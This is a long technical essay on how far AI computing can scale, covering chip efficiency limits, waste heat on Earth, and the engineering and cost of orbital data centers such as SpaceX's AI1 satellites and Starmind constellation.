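The estimate probably overstates how efficient conventional chips can become. The shortest wires it counts are those inside an arithmetic unit, and it leaves out the longer connections to memory, which use so much energy today. It also assumes transistors much smaller than those in the industry's roadmap, which expects the spacing between transistor gates to shrink only from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037. The efficiency of a chip that has to fetch large amounts of data could stop improving long before it reached 4.7e15.

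The ceiling on chip efficiency also limits how cheap computation can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 1e22 16-bit operations on a chip at the central estimate of that ceiling. Even if chips were free, the cost per operation couldn't fall further unless electricity became cheaper.

Ho and colleagues excluded optical links between components, analog circuits and designs that calculate inside the memory. They also excluded reversible computing, which would change the limit more fundamentally. Landauer's minimum applies only to erased information, so a circuit that kept enough information to run each step backward would have no fixed minimum energy per operation. Such a circuit would have to change its voltages gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply. Slower switching wastes less energy, but each chip does less work per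 second, which is a poor trade while chips are scarcer than power. Engineers would also have to redesign the circuits substantially so that signals arrive at the right times.

### The heat from a petawatt

Data centers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) assumes the same of all human energy use. A petawatt (a million gigawatts) of computing would add about 2 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, which covers about 510 trillion square meters.

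The Earth absorbs far more than a petawatt of sunlight. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, which averages 340 over the whole globe, including the night side. The Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the other 240 or so. A petawatt of computing would add about 2 watts per square meter, or 0.8% of the sunlight absorbed, but that is about two-thirds of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases humans have added to the air, which is about 3 watts per square meter.

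The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives a rough estimate of the warming. The power that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would have to be about 0.2% hotter to radiate 0.8% more heat. It radiates to space as if it were at 255 kelvin, which makes the increase about half a degree Celsius. The real warming would be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas.

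*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the same law but sets its limit where the surface reaches 100°C. If the Earth radiated perfectly and had no atmosphere, that would take about 440 petawatts of added heat. This limit is much too lax, since the climate would become dangerous long before then. One petawatt is a more useful marker, because its effect would be comparable to the climate change that governments already struggle with.

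The heat that electricity generation adds to the Earth depends on the source. Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel, so all of it is new heat. Wind and hydroelectric power may add no direct heat, because they draw on energy that sunlight has already delivered. Solar panels on the ground also use sunlight that would have arrived anyway, but they add some heat where they are darker than the land they cover. Solar power at this scale would instead be limited by land. A square meter of panel rated at 200 watts averages about 50 watts if it produces a quarter of its rated output, so a petawatt would need 20 million square kilometers of panels, roughly twice the area of the United States.

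### Fifteen doublings

All the AI chips sold through the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW at full power, by Epoch AI's count. Each doubling of that figure also doubles the heat:

| Power | Doublings from 30 GW | Heat per square meter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 GW, AI chips at the end of 2025 | 0 | 0.00006 watts |
| 1 TW | 5 | 0.002 watts |
| 3.5 TW, the world's average electricity output | 7 | 0.007 watts |
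| 20 TW, roughly all human energy use | 9 | 0.04 watts |
| 100 TW | 12 | 0.2 watts |
| 1 PW | 15 | 2 watts |

Actual use is lower, so the true distance may be closer to 16 doublings. Ostrovsky says that data centers' power needs have roughly doubled every year. Another 15 years at that pace would bring AI to a petawatt at the end of 2040. After only seven years, AI would already use as much electricity as the whole world generates now. A petawatt is nearly 300 times that amount, and about 50 times all the energy humans now use. Reaching a petawatt would take something like the largely automated economy discussed in an interview by the research group Forethought, an economy that could double in size about once a year.

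For data centers that burn gas, carbon dioxide is a much more immediate concern than heat. The heat released by all human energy use adds only about 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases humans have emitted, much of them from burning fuel, add about 3.

Within these two limits, computing capacity on Earth could grow by a factor of roughly 6 to 10 million, because power could grow about 33,000-fold before it reached a petawatt and conventional chips might become 170 to 310 times more efficient. Even at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, that would take about 13 years. By contrast, grid connections, transformers and chip factories are already delaying projects planned for this decade.

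The heat limit is distant even at Terafab's full target of 1 TW of new computing a year. If all of that hardware stayed on Earth and never wore out, it would take a century to reach 100 TW, which would add a tenth as much heat as a petawatt. Waste heat is therefore no reason to move data centers into space in the 2020s. Hardware in space radiates its heat away without warming the Earth, but this becomes a serious argument for moving computing there only at hundreds of terawatts or more, as in the proposals to build petawatts of computing with lunar factories.

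## Sunlight, heat and weight in orbit

A computing satellite has to generate its own electricity and get rid of its own heat, and a rocket has to lift the equipment for both. Engineers compare this equipment by specific power, the number of watts each kilogram generates, uses or radiates.

### Choosing an orbit

A satellite 400–500 km up circles the Earth about 15 times a day. In most orbits at that height, it spends about 40% of each lap in shadow. Sunlight there delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, but Nishball and colleagues calculate that the satellite receives only about 800 on average. To keep 120 kW of chips running through 38 minutes of darkness, it would need at least 76 kilowatt-hours of batteries, plus extra panels to recharge them. The batteries would discharge and recharge almost 30,000 times in five years.

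A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this. The satellite passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, with the Sun always off to one side. An orbit normally keeps its orientation relative to the stars, so the Sun would drift out of position as the Earth moved around it. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the orbit. At altitudes of 500–1,000 km and a tilt of roughly 97–99 degrees, the orbit turns exactly once a year, which keeps it aligned with the Sun. The satellite can still spend up to 35 minutes a day in shadow, but a much smaller battery is enough.

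Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a panel in this orbit yields three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. A panel in sunlight 95% of the time receives about 1,290 watts per square meter on average. Manufacturers rate panels at 1,000 watts of sunlight per square meter, and a panel at a good site on the ground averages 28–32% of its rated output over a year, so the orbital panel produces 4 to 4.6 times as much energy.

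*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, gives a higher figure of up to eight times because it compares a panel in orbit with one at mid-latitude, where there is less sun. The lower range is more relevant to a developer choosing between orbit and a desert.

The dawn-dusk orbit has limited room. Estimates of how many satellites can fit in all of low Earth orbit, up to 2,000 km, range from about 100,000 to more than a million, depending on how far apart they have to stay. The dawn-dusk band is only a small part of that space. SpaceX nevertheless has permission from the US Federal Communications Commission to launch a million computing satellites, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). At 120 kW each, they would supply 120 GW, about four times the power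 of all the AI chips sold through the end of 2025.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think terawatts could fit in the band. One terawatt would take 8.3 million satellites of 120 kW, so operators would have to pack them tightly or build them much larger. Google's design packs them tightly, with 81 satellites in a cluster 2 km across and neighbors 100–200 meters apart. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger structure, a chain of computers and solar panels on a long tether that would supply 2–20 MW. A terawatt would then take at least 50,000 chains. There is constant sunlight much farther out, at a point between the Earth and the Sun, but a signal would take about 10 seconds to get there and back.

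### Sizing a 120 kW satellite

Solar cells that convert 22% of sunlight into electricity produce about 299 watts per square meter in orbit. A satellite that supplies 120 kW to its chips therefore needs about 400 square meters of panels, slightly less than a basketball court.

On Earth, air or water carries heat away from the chips, but in a vacuum the satellite can shed its 120 kW only as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law, which also governs how the Earth cools, gives the rate:

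*watts radiated per square meter = εσT⁴*

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *σ* is a constant, 5.67e-8. The emissivity, *ε*, is the ratio of the heat the surface radiates to what a perfect radiator would radiate at the same temperature. At 27°C (300 kelvin) and an emissivity of 0.9, a surface radiates 413 watts per square meter. A flat panel radiates from both faces, or about 830 watts per square meter of panel, so radiating 120 kW takes about 145 square meters.

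The radiator also absorbs some heat. Forethought assumes it has white paint that absorbs only 9% of sunlight. But a surface that emits infrared well absorbs it equally well, so the paint absorbs about 90% of the infrared that reaches it from the Earth. If the radiator stays edge-on to the Sun, heat from the Earth raises the required area to about 157 square meters. If one face is in full sunlight, the required area rises to about 187 square meters.

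(Forethought's own formula counts only 9% of the Earth's infrared, which makes its radiators look about 8% too good. It also assumes that one face is always in full sunlight, though, and a designer can avoid that.)

SpaceX has published the main figures for its first computing satellite, AI1. The power and weight below come from SpaceX's project page, *Starmind*. The panel area is calculated from the 150 kW array and 250 watts per square meter that Quartz (2026) reports. The radiator area comes from Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*.

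| | Calculation above | AI1 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 120 kW | 120 kW average, 150 kW peak |
| Solar panels | 400 m² | About 600 m² |
| Radiators | 145–187 m² | Up to 110 m² |
| Total weight, at 70 kW per ton | – | 1.7–2.1 tons |

AI1's radiators are smaller than the calculation calls for, so they have to run hotter. SpaceQ describes them as double-sided. If the 110 square meters includes only one side of each panel, the radiators must reach about 53°C to shed 120 kW while edge-on to the Sun. That looks feasible, since modern chips slow down at around 83–85°C and run 15–25°C warmer than their coolant, and Forethought puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at 40–60°C. The 150 kW peak is harder because it would require radiators at about 71°C. The satellite could probably run at that power only in bursts, while the coolant and structure absorbed some of the heat.

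The AI1 satellite may also be short of power. In December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a compact rack for orbit designed with SpaceX, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Even at the lower setting of 1,800 watts each, the GPUs draw about 130 kW. If each AI1 carries one rack, SpaceX will have to run the chips below that setting or enlarge the satellite.

AI1's extra panel area helps make up for the output its solar cells lose as they degrade. Forethought expects ordinary silicon cells to lose 8% of their output each year in orbit, leaving 66% after five years. Cells designed for space lose only about 0.2% a year but cost at least a hundred times as much per watt, so using them makes little sense when the chips will be obsolete in five years.

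### How heavy the radiators have to be

Nishball and colleagues call cooling the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit, while SpaceX lists "superior cooling" as an advantage. SpaceX's claim is about electricity. Radiators use little of it, and the company says its satellites cut the power needed for cooling by an order of magnitude compared with data centers on Earth. The skeptics are worried about size and weight. Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official now at Harvard, told Michigan Public (2026) that needing massive radiators as well as massive solar arrays means either very large satellites or very large constellations.

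The skeptics usually cite the International Space Station. Its radiators can shed about 70 kW, half the heat of one of Nvidia's current racks. They cover 325 square meters according to Nishball and colleagues, or 422 according to Tom's Hardware. Forethought says they shed about 13 watts per kilogram and estimates that new designs could shed roughly 170–360.

| Radiator | Watts per kg | Mass for 120 kW | Mass for 1 GW |
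|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | 13 | 9.2 tons | 77,000 tons |
| Carbon panels, extrapolated from NASA ground tests | 90 | 1.3 tons | 11,000 tons |
| Forethought's cautious design, at 20°C | 175 | 0.7 tons | 5,700 tons |
| Forethought's light design, at 40°C | 360 | 0.3 tons | 2,800 tons |

With Space Station technology, the radiators alone would weigh more than four times as much as AI1. Forethought says there has been little commercial pressure to improve space radiators because they are a small part of the cost of launching and operating a satellite. The Space Station's radiators also run cold, with ammonia leaving them at about −40°C. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, raising the temperature to 20–40°C increases the heat each square meter sheds by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3.

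The other factor of five to eight has to come from lighter construction, and this part of the estimate is less certain. Forethought assumes thin carbon-fiber panels weighing 1.6–2.4 kg per square meter and adds 50% for pumps and pipes. It lists no armor against micrometeoroids, which could puncture a pipe and drain the coolant. AI1 has shielding and spare pumping loops for this reason. No company or agency has flown radiators of this kind at the scale of a data center.

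The solar array also makes up much of the weight. Forethought calculates that an array like the one on Starlink V3, SpaceX's new communications satellite, produces 91 watts per kilogram, and a stripped-down version produces 189. At 150 kW, the first would weigh 1.6 tons and the second 0.8 tons.

The heavier array and the cautious radiator together weigh 2.3 tons, which is more than AI1's stated weight even without any chips. The light versions total 1.1 tons, leaving between half a ton and a ton for the rack, structure and thrusters. SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton is therefore plausible only if the company can make the array, the radiator or both much lighter than the cautious designs. For comparison, the estimates in Google's paper imply that a current Starlink satellite generates about 49 kW per ton, and it doesn't have to cool a rack of AI chips.

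Designers could save weight by combining parts. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting solar cells, chips and a radiator in the same panel. Spreading the chips out shortens the distance heat has to travel, which reduces the need for pipes and pumps. Google expects large-scale systems to move toward integrated designs.

Heat is already a practical problem in orbit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that temperature and available energy limited how much of its computing capacity the research satellite BUPT-1 could use. In another test, heat interrupted a model that processes images and text, so the operators needed software that could save its work and resume later. BUPT-1 is far smaller than AI1, so its results can't settle how well large radiators would work, but they do show why a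 chip's rated speed is a poor guide to what it can sustain in orbit.

### Failures nobody can repair

Technicians routinely replace broken GPUs on Earth, but a GPU that fails in orbit stays broken. Its share of the solar panels and radiators is then wasted unless the other chips can use it.

Forethought assumes that 9% of the working chips fail each year, based on a cluster of 16,384 H100s that Meta ran on the ground. After five years, 62% of the chips (0.91⁵) would still work, and the satellite would have averaged about 80% of its original capacity. Meta's cluster had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about 17% a year, so the 9% must leave out many of these failures. Nishball and colleagues use a lower rate, in which 3–6% of GPUs need human intervention each year.

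| Chips lost per year | Left after five years | Spares needed to end at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 16% |
| 6% | 73% | 36% |
| 9% | 62% | 60% |

Nishball and colleagues allow for about 20% spares in orbit. That would keep a satellite at full capacity for five years only if fewer than about 4% of its chips failed each year.

The panels wear out at a similar pace to the chips, so the lost power matters less. If AI1's array loses 8% a year, its output falls from 150 kW to 99 kW in five years, but by then the surviving chips need only about 75 kW at Forethought's failure rate. SpaceX could therefore fit a smaller array, though Forethought didn't include this saving in its model.

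Nobody knows the failure rate for AI chips in orbit. A satellite has no dust or humidity, and in a dawn-dusk orbit its temperature should be fairly steady, but the hardware has to survive the launch and years of radiation.

### Radiation damage and bit errors

Radiation harms chips in two ways. It builds up charge in their insulating layers over the years, which eventually ruins the chips. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1, without doing lasting damage.

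Google tested both effects by firing a beam of protons at its Trillium TPU. Behind 10 mm of aluminum, a chip in the planned orbit would absorb about 150 rad of radiation a year, or 750 rad over five years. The high-bandwidth memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, almost three times the expected five-year dose. One chip received 15,000 rad without any permanent failure.

The most troublesome bit errors are silent data corruption, in which the chip returns a wrong result without warning. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw about one case per 17 rad of radiation, or nine a year for each chip in orbit. If the chip answers one request per second, about one answer in 3 million is affected. They consider that rate probably acceptable for inference.

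Training is more vulnerable to errors, because one error can spread through the shared model. In a run on 100,000 chips, silent errors would occur about every 36 seconds. Google says the effect on training needs more study.

Memory errors look more common than Forethought suggests. It estimates 0.01–0.1 uncorrectable errors per GPU per year, on the grounds that standard error-correcting codes repair nearly all flipped bits. Google's test produced one uncorrectable memory error for every 44 rad, which would be more than three a year at the expected dose. The test was small and used different chips, but its measurement deserves more weight than the estimate. Software can recover from such errors by restarting the job, because the memory reports them.

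Behind the same shielding, the radiation dose rises from about 50 rad a year at 400 km to 1,000–2,000 at 800 km. SpaceQ gives AI1's altitude as 600–800 km. Within one to two years, the accumulated dose at 800 km would pass the level at which Google's memory began to fail. Thicker shielding would reduce the dose but add weight.

Tests in orbit have begun. The startup Starcloud launched an H100 on a 60 kg satellite in 2025, and Google launched a satellite carrying TPUs on October 1, 2026, according to The Blaze's *SpaceX's newest launch just took the first step to fill the skies* (2026). Google was still collecting data a few days later.

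### Debris

Forethought reports that Starlink satellites have spent a combined 27,000 years in orbit without a confirmed failure from a debris strike. That record doesn't rule out a rate as high as one failure per 9,000 satellite-years. Counting its radiators, AI1 has nearly seven times the panel area of a current Starlink. If the risk rises in proportion to area, debris could disable up to 750 out of a million AI1 satellites each year. Far more computing would be lost to chips failing on their own.

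The larger danger is to other spacecraft. Each destroyed satellite leaves fragments that can hit others, and in the worst case, called Kessler syndrome, the collisions multiply until a band of orbits becomes unusable. SpaceX's million satellites would be roughly 50 times the number in orbit when Forethought wrote, and concentrated in sun-synchronous orbits, which are already among the most crowded with debris.

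Each Starlink satellite makes 35–40 small course changes a year to avoid collisions. At that rate, a million satellites would make at least 35 million a year. Forethought thinks better traffic control and eventually debris removal could keep the collision risk manageable. It also suggests spreading satellites into higher orbits, but radiation is worse there.

Satellites usually burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. If each one lasts five years, about 200,000 satellites from a fleet of a million would come down each year, weighing at least 340,000 tons in total. The burning metal leaves aluminum oxide, which may affect ozone and temperatures high in the atmosphere.

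### Sending the power down instead

A company could also leave the chips on Earth and beam solar power down to them from orbit. The chips would then be easy to repair, and radiation wouldn't be a problem. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer to put the computers in orbit because sending power to Earth has been a major obstacle for such schemes.

In the most common design, solar panels produce electricity, a transmitter converts it into microwaves, and a large antenna aims them at the ground. A field of small antennas called a rectenna then turns the microwaves back into electricity. Each conversion loses energy. If the transmitter converts 70% of the electricity into microwaves, and the rectenna catches 84% of the beam and converts 80% of what it catches, about 47% of the electricity reaches the data center. That cuts the orbital panel's advantage over a panel at a good site on the ground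 from 4–4.6 times to about two.

The beam also spreads out on its way down, by an amount that depends on the wavelength and the size of the transmitter:

*width of the beam's central spot = 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of transmitter*

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, stays above the same place on Earth. If it sent down power as microwaves with a wavelength of 12 cm from a transmitter 1 km wide, the beam would cover a spot on the ground almost 11 km across, or 90 square kilometers. A receiving antenna (rectenna) that size delivering 1 GW would produce about 11 watts per square meter. Ordinary solar panels on the ground average about 50, so the rectenna would have to deliver nearly 5 GW to match them. However, a rectenna can be an open mesh, so farmers could still use the land underneath.

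A satellite in low orbit could use a much smaller receiver, but it stays over any one ground station for only 5–7 minutes at a time. Lasers also make a narrower beam because their wavelength is shorter, but clouds block them.

NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) estimated that power from two designs would cost $610 and $1,590 per MWh, compared with $110–170 for power generated beside a data center. With much more favorable assumptions, including cheaper launches and longer-lasting hardware, the estimates fell to $30 and $80.

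Tests of beaming power have used far less than a gigawatt. In 1975 NASA engineers beamed about 30 kW roughly a mile across the California desert. A gigawatt is more than 30,000 times as much. In 2023 a Caltech experiment in orbit sent microwaves that a receiver on a campus rooftop detected, but they were far too weak to power anything.

Beaming wouldn't eliminate the radiators either. To deliver 1 GW at 47% efficiency, the satellites would have to generate about 2.1 GW, and their transmitters would turn 0.6 GW of that into heat. The satellites would need more than twice the solar panels of an orbital data center with 1 GW of chips and would still have to shed almost two-thirds as much heat.

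## What orbital computing costs and how fast it could be launched

An orbital data center needs no land, fuel or grid connection, but its owner has to buy a satellite and a launch as well as the chips. Forethought calculates that computing in orbit would become slightly cheaper than on the ground if launch costs fell from around $1,500 per kilogram today to about $100. Nishball and colleagues estimate that computing in orbit costs more than four times as much as on the ground in 2026, and expect the two to cost the same around 2040.

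### Launch cost and reuse

SpaceX's Starship has two stages. A booster called Super Heavy does the first part of the climb, and an upper stage called the Ship carries the cargo to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again, which would spread the cost of building them over many flights:

*launch cost per kilogram = (booster cost ÷ booster flights + Ship cost ÷ Ship flights + operations per flight) ÷ payload*

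Forethought assumes that a booster costs $60 million and a Ship $30 million:

| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Vehicle cost per flight | Operations per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 tons | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 tons | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 tons | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 tons | $51 |
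| 100 | 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 tons | $19 |

A reusable Ship carries less payload because it needs fuel to land. Most of the savings from reuse come in the first ten flights. After about 25 flights, operations cost more than the vehicle, so further savings depend on cheap inspections and repairs. Propellant and ground crews keep the cost from falling below about $13 per kilogram.

These are SpaceX's own costs. Other companies would pay whatever SpaceX charged, and Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only cheap heavy-lift launch provider for several years.

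By December 2026, SpaceX had flown 15 full-scale Starships, two of which reached orbit. The first reached orbit in September, according to IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits*. In November, the second flight's upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned to the launch tower, where SpaceX caught an upper stage for the first time. The booster ran low on fuel, missed its catch and exploded over the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX had caught three boosters before, according to AP's *SpaceX makes first launch pad catch of Starship after its orbital return* (2026), and had reflown some of them, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026).

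SpaceX has yet to fly a Ship twice or recover both stages from one launch. Even the $228 in the second row of the table would require boosters that last ten flights. That seems achievable, since boosters on SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9 typically fly about 15 times. The Ship is harder to reuse because it returns from orbit, much faster than a booster comes down, and its underside heats to more than 1,400°C. SpaceX said the heat shield appeared to work well in November, but one landing isn't enough to establish how many flights it will survive or how much repair it will need between them.

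### Two cost models

Forethought added up the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, with the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case:

| Scenario | Everything except computing hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | $12.0 billion | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $11.2 billion | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, solar and batteries only | $16.9 billion | $42.5 billion |
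| Orbit, $250 per kg | $22.6 billion | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, $100 per kg | $9.4 billion | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, $50 per kg | $4.7 billion | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume equipment that is 17% and 54% lighter than its counterpart on the ground.

Solar power in orbit costs about the same as solar power on the ground when launch costs $250 per kilogram. A solar array like Starlink's costs about $1,200 and weighs 17.6 kg for each kilowatt it supplies around the clock. Launching it adds $4,400, for a total of about $5,600, the same as ground solar panels with batteries and a backup gas turbine. The whole data center needs a launch cost nearer $100 per kilogram to break even, because the rest of the satellite has to be launched too.

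Nishball and colleagues priced their cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs for 2026, both on the ground and in orbit:

| Cost per GPU-hour | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building and power equipment, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
| Operations, including electricity | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 |
| Total after spares and downtime | $2.49 | $10.91 |

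The servers cost more per hour in orbit mainly because investors would demand a higher return on an unproven business, 15% a year instead of 10.3%. The last row assumes that orbital operators need 20% spare chips and lose 5% of computing time to radiation, while operators on the ground need up to 5% spares.

Nishball and colleagues expect the extra cost of computing in orbit to fall to about 30% by the early 2030s. In a second scenario, which they name after Elon Musk, data centers on the ground become much harder and more expensive to build, and computing in orbit costs nearly the same as on the ground by then.

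### Why the estimates differ

The two models can be compared by converting the hourly costs to dollars per gigawatt over five years. Nishball and colleagues' ground data center then costs about $13 billion, not counting computing hardware, close to Forethought's $12.0 billion with grid power. The difference is almost entirely in orbit:

| Orbital cost per gigawatt, except computing hardware | Forethought, at $100 per kg | Nishball and colleagues, 2026 |
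|---|---|---|
| Launch | $4.8 billion | $52 billion |
| Satellite | $4.6 billion | $49 billion |
| Financing and operations | – | $51 billion |
| Total | $9.4 billion | About $150 billion |

(Forethought's split between launch and satellite is approximate. It follows from the radiators' share of the satellite's mass and includes the extra hardware needed to make up for failed chips.)

The launch figures differ mostly because of the price per kilogram. Forethought's estimate uses a launch price of $100 per kilogram and satellites that produce about 29 kW per ton. At today's $1,400–1,800 per kilogram, Nishball and colleagues' launch cost of $1.6 million would cover about a ton, which implies a similar 27–34 kW per ton. Most of the gap will disappear if Starship launches become cheap.

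The date when orbit matches the ground on cost depends on the price of satellites as well as launches, and cheaper launches wouldn't close the tenfold gap in the price of the satellite. If launches were free and every other 2026 assumption stayed the same, orbit would still cost about 2.7 times as much as the ground. Nishball and colleagues priced a small satellite with current technology, and they describe deployments of this size as too small to be economical. Forethought assumes much cheaper hardware, including ordinary silicon solar cells. SpaceX can mass-produce spacecraft, having launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, but nobody has a production line for computing satellites yet.

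Heavy radiators could also delay it. Forethought estimates that radiators no better than the Space Station's would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. That looks too low, because at 13 watts per kilogram they would weigh about 71,000 tons more than in Forethought's cautious design, and launching the extra weight would cost nearly $18 billion.

The cost advantage Forethought finds for orbit at $100 per kilogram also depends on how it counts failures. It adds 38% to the cost of launch and non-computing hardware but not to the cost of chips, reasoning that operators on Earth have to replace dead chips too. Nishball and colleagues apply their allowance for spares and downtime to all costs, including chips. With their method, Forethought's estimate for orbit would rise from $35.0 billion to about $41 billion, compared with just under $40 billion for a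 grid-powered site.

In both models, satellites need replacing after five years, while the building on the ground lasts 15 or 20. Nishball and colleagues assume that from 2032 robots will extend the life of orbital infrastructure to ten years, so their 2040 date depends on repairs in space that nobody can do today.

### How much orbit can save

Moving computing to orbit mainly saves money on power and buildings, but chips account for most of the cost. In Forethought's cheapest ground scenario, chips make up 70% of the total, so even if everything else in orbit were free, the total would fall by only 30%. In Forethought's most optimistic orbital case, with launches at $50 per kilogram, the saving is 18%.

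Losing chips early can cancel the savings on electricity. If $25.6 billion of computing hardware lasts four years instead of five, the owner loses about $5 billion of its value, more than the $3.1 billion that five years of grid electricity would cost at $70 per megawatt-hour.

Orbital data centers could still be worth the extra cost if they could be running sooner than those on the ground. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, Forethought's orbital data center costs $10.6 billion more than one on the grid. That is less than a gigawatt of computing earns in a year, so going to orbit might pay for itself if it avoided a delay of a year or more. But generating power on site also avoids the wait for a grid connection, and it adds only about $4 billion. As long as chips are scarcer than power, launching them into orbit does not increase the world's supply of computing.

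### Flights for 100 gigawatts a year

In the filing for its stock market listing in May 2026, SpaceX said its long-term goal was to launch 100 GW of computing a year. In its earlier application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), it had equated this with a million tons of satellites, according to the data center company Introl (2026). That works out to 100 kW per ton, more than the 70 kW per ton SpaceX now gives for AI1.

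| Power per ton | Weight of 100 GW | Flights, at 150–200 tons each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW, SpaceX's application | 1 million tons | 5,000–6,700 |
| 70 kW, AI1 | 1.4 million tons | 7,100–9,500 |
| 29 kW, Forethought at $100 per kg | 3.4 million tons | 17,000–23,000 |

Even the lowest figure means about 14 flights a day. SpaceX made 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. When Forethought wrote in May, US aviation regulators allowed at most 145 Starship launches a year from the approved sites. At 100 kW per ton, those launches could carry 2.2–2.9 GW of computing. Forethought assumes heavier satellites and estimates roughly 0.5 GW.

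Regulators could raise the limit, and two executive orders from 2025 tell federal agencies to speed up launch approvals. SpaceX expects to begin flying Starship from Florida within a few months. But if each Ship lasts ten flights, launching 100 GW a year would take at least 500–670 new Ships annually, and SpaceX's eventual goal is to build about 365 a year. If each Ship lasts 25 flights, the requirement falls to 200–270.

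In the slower of Forethought's two scenarios, SpaceX has 18 Starships in 2031, each flies every six days, and their 1,095 flights put about 4 GW in orbit. Each Starship would make 61 flights that year, but the $100-per-kilogram cost estimate assumes that each lasts only ten. With that lifetime, the 18 Starships would put less than 1 GW in orbit.

In the fast path, SpaceX is reusing Starships rapidly by 2027, has at least 48 of them by early 2028 and makes more than 10,000 flights that year. Up to 100 GW of computing is then running in orbit by the end of 2030. SpaceX would have to go from catching its first Ship to flying each one about once a day within roughly a year. Its record turnaround for a Falcon booster is nine days.

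### The FCC license

On November 25, 2026, the FCC conditionally approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million computing satellites, called Starmind. The order sets four deadlines, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026):

| Deadline | Satellites in operation |
|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 |
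| November 2038 | 500,000 |
| November 2040 | 1 million |

SpaceX could lose the authorization if it misses one. The license runs for 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working.

If SpaceX only just meets each deadline, it will have to add 250,000 satellites a year in the last two years. At AI1's estimated weight of 1.7–2.1 tons, launching them would take 2,100–3,500 Starship flights a year, plus more to replace satellites at the end of their five-year lives. At 120 kW each, the new satellites would add 30 GW a year, less than a third of SpaceX's goal of 100 GW. At 100 GW a year, SpaceX would reach the license's satellite limit in about 14 months, unless later satellites are more powerful.

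The FCC approved radio use only for backup links and for tracking and controlling the satellites, which will normally communicate by laser, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The approved orbits lie between 500 and 1,002 km. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris below 600 km, but the company must submit a final plan and apply to change its license before it puts satellites any higher. SpaceQ gives AI1's altitude as 600–800 km, so the first satellites may need that license change.

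Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application. Amazon called it a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan," according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Amazon has fallen behind on its own competing satellite network. By June 2026 it had launched 331 satellites, about a fifth of the number due by the end of July. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* (2026) reports that the FCC waived that deadline but suspended the network's priority over other operators' radio signals. SpaceX may get similar leniency if it falls behind.

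The license is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX will build the whole constellation. The FCC has also been loosening the rules meant to discourage speculative applications. In July it voted to stop requiring bonds from low-orbit satellite operators, except those that seek priority through a joint review of competing applications, according to National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026).

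Paying for the satellites would be much harder than getting permission. SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* cites an Ars Technica estimate that a bare-bones deployment would cost at least $1 trillion. At Forethought's $100-per-kilogram costs, a million AI1 satellites (120 GW) would come to about $1.1 trillion without the computing hardware, which would add another $3 trillion.

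### Forecasts and rivals

Musk has claimed that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. In February 2026 he predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing a year, more than the total then running on Earth. Launching 300 GW a year by about 2031 would take 15,000–20,000 Starship flights a year, based on SpaceX's own figure of 100 kW per ton.

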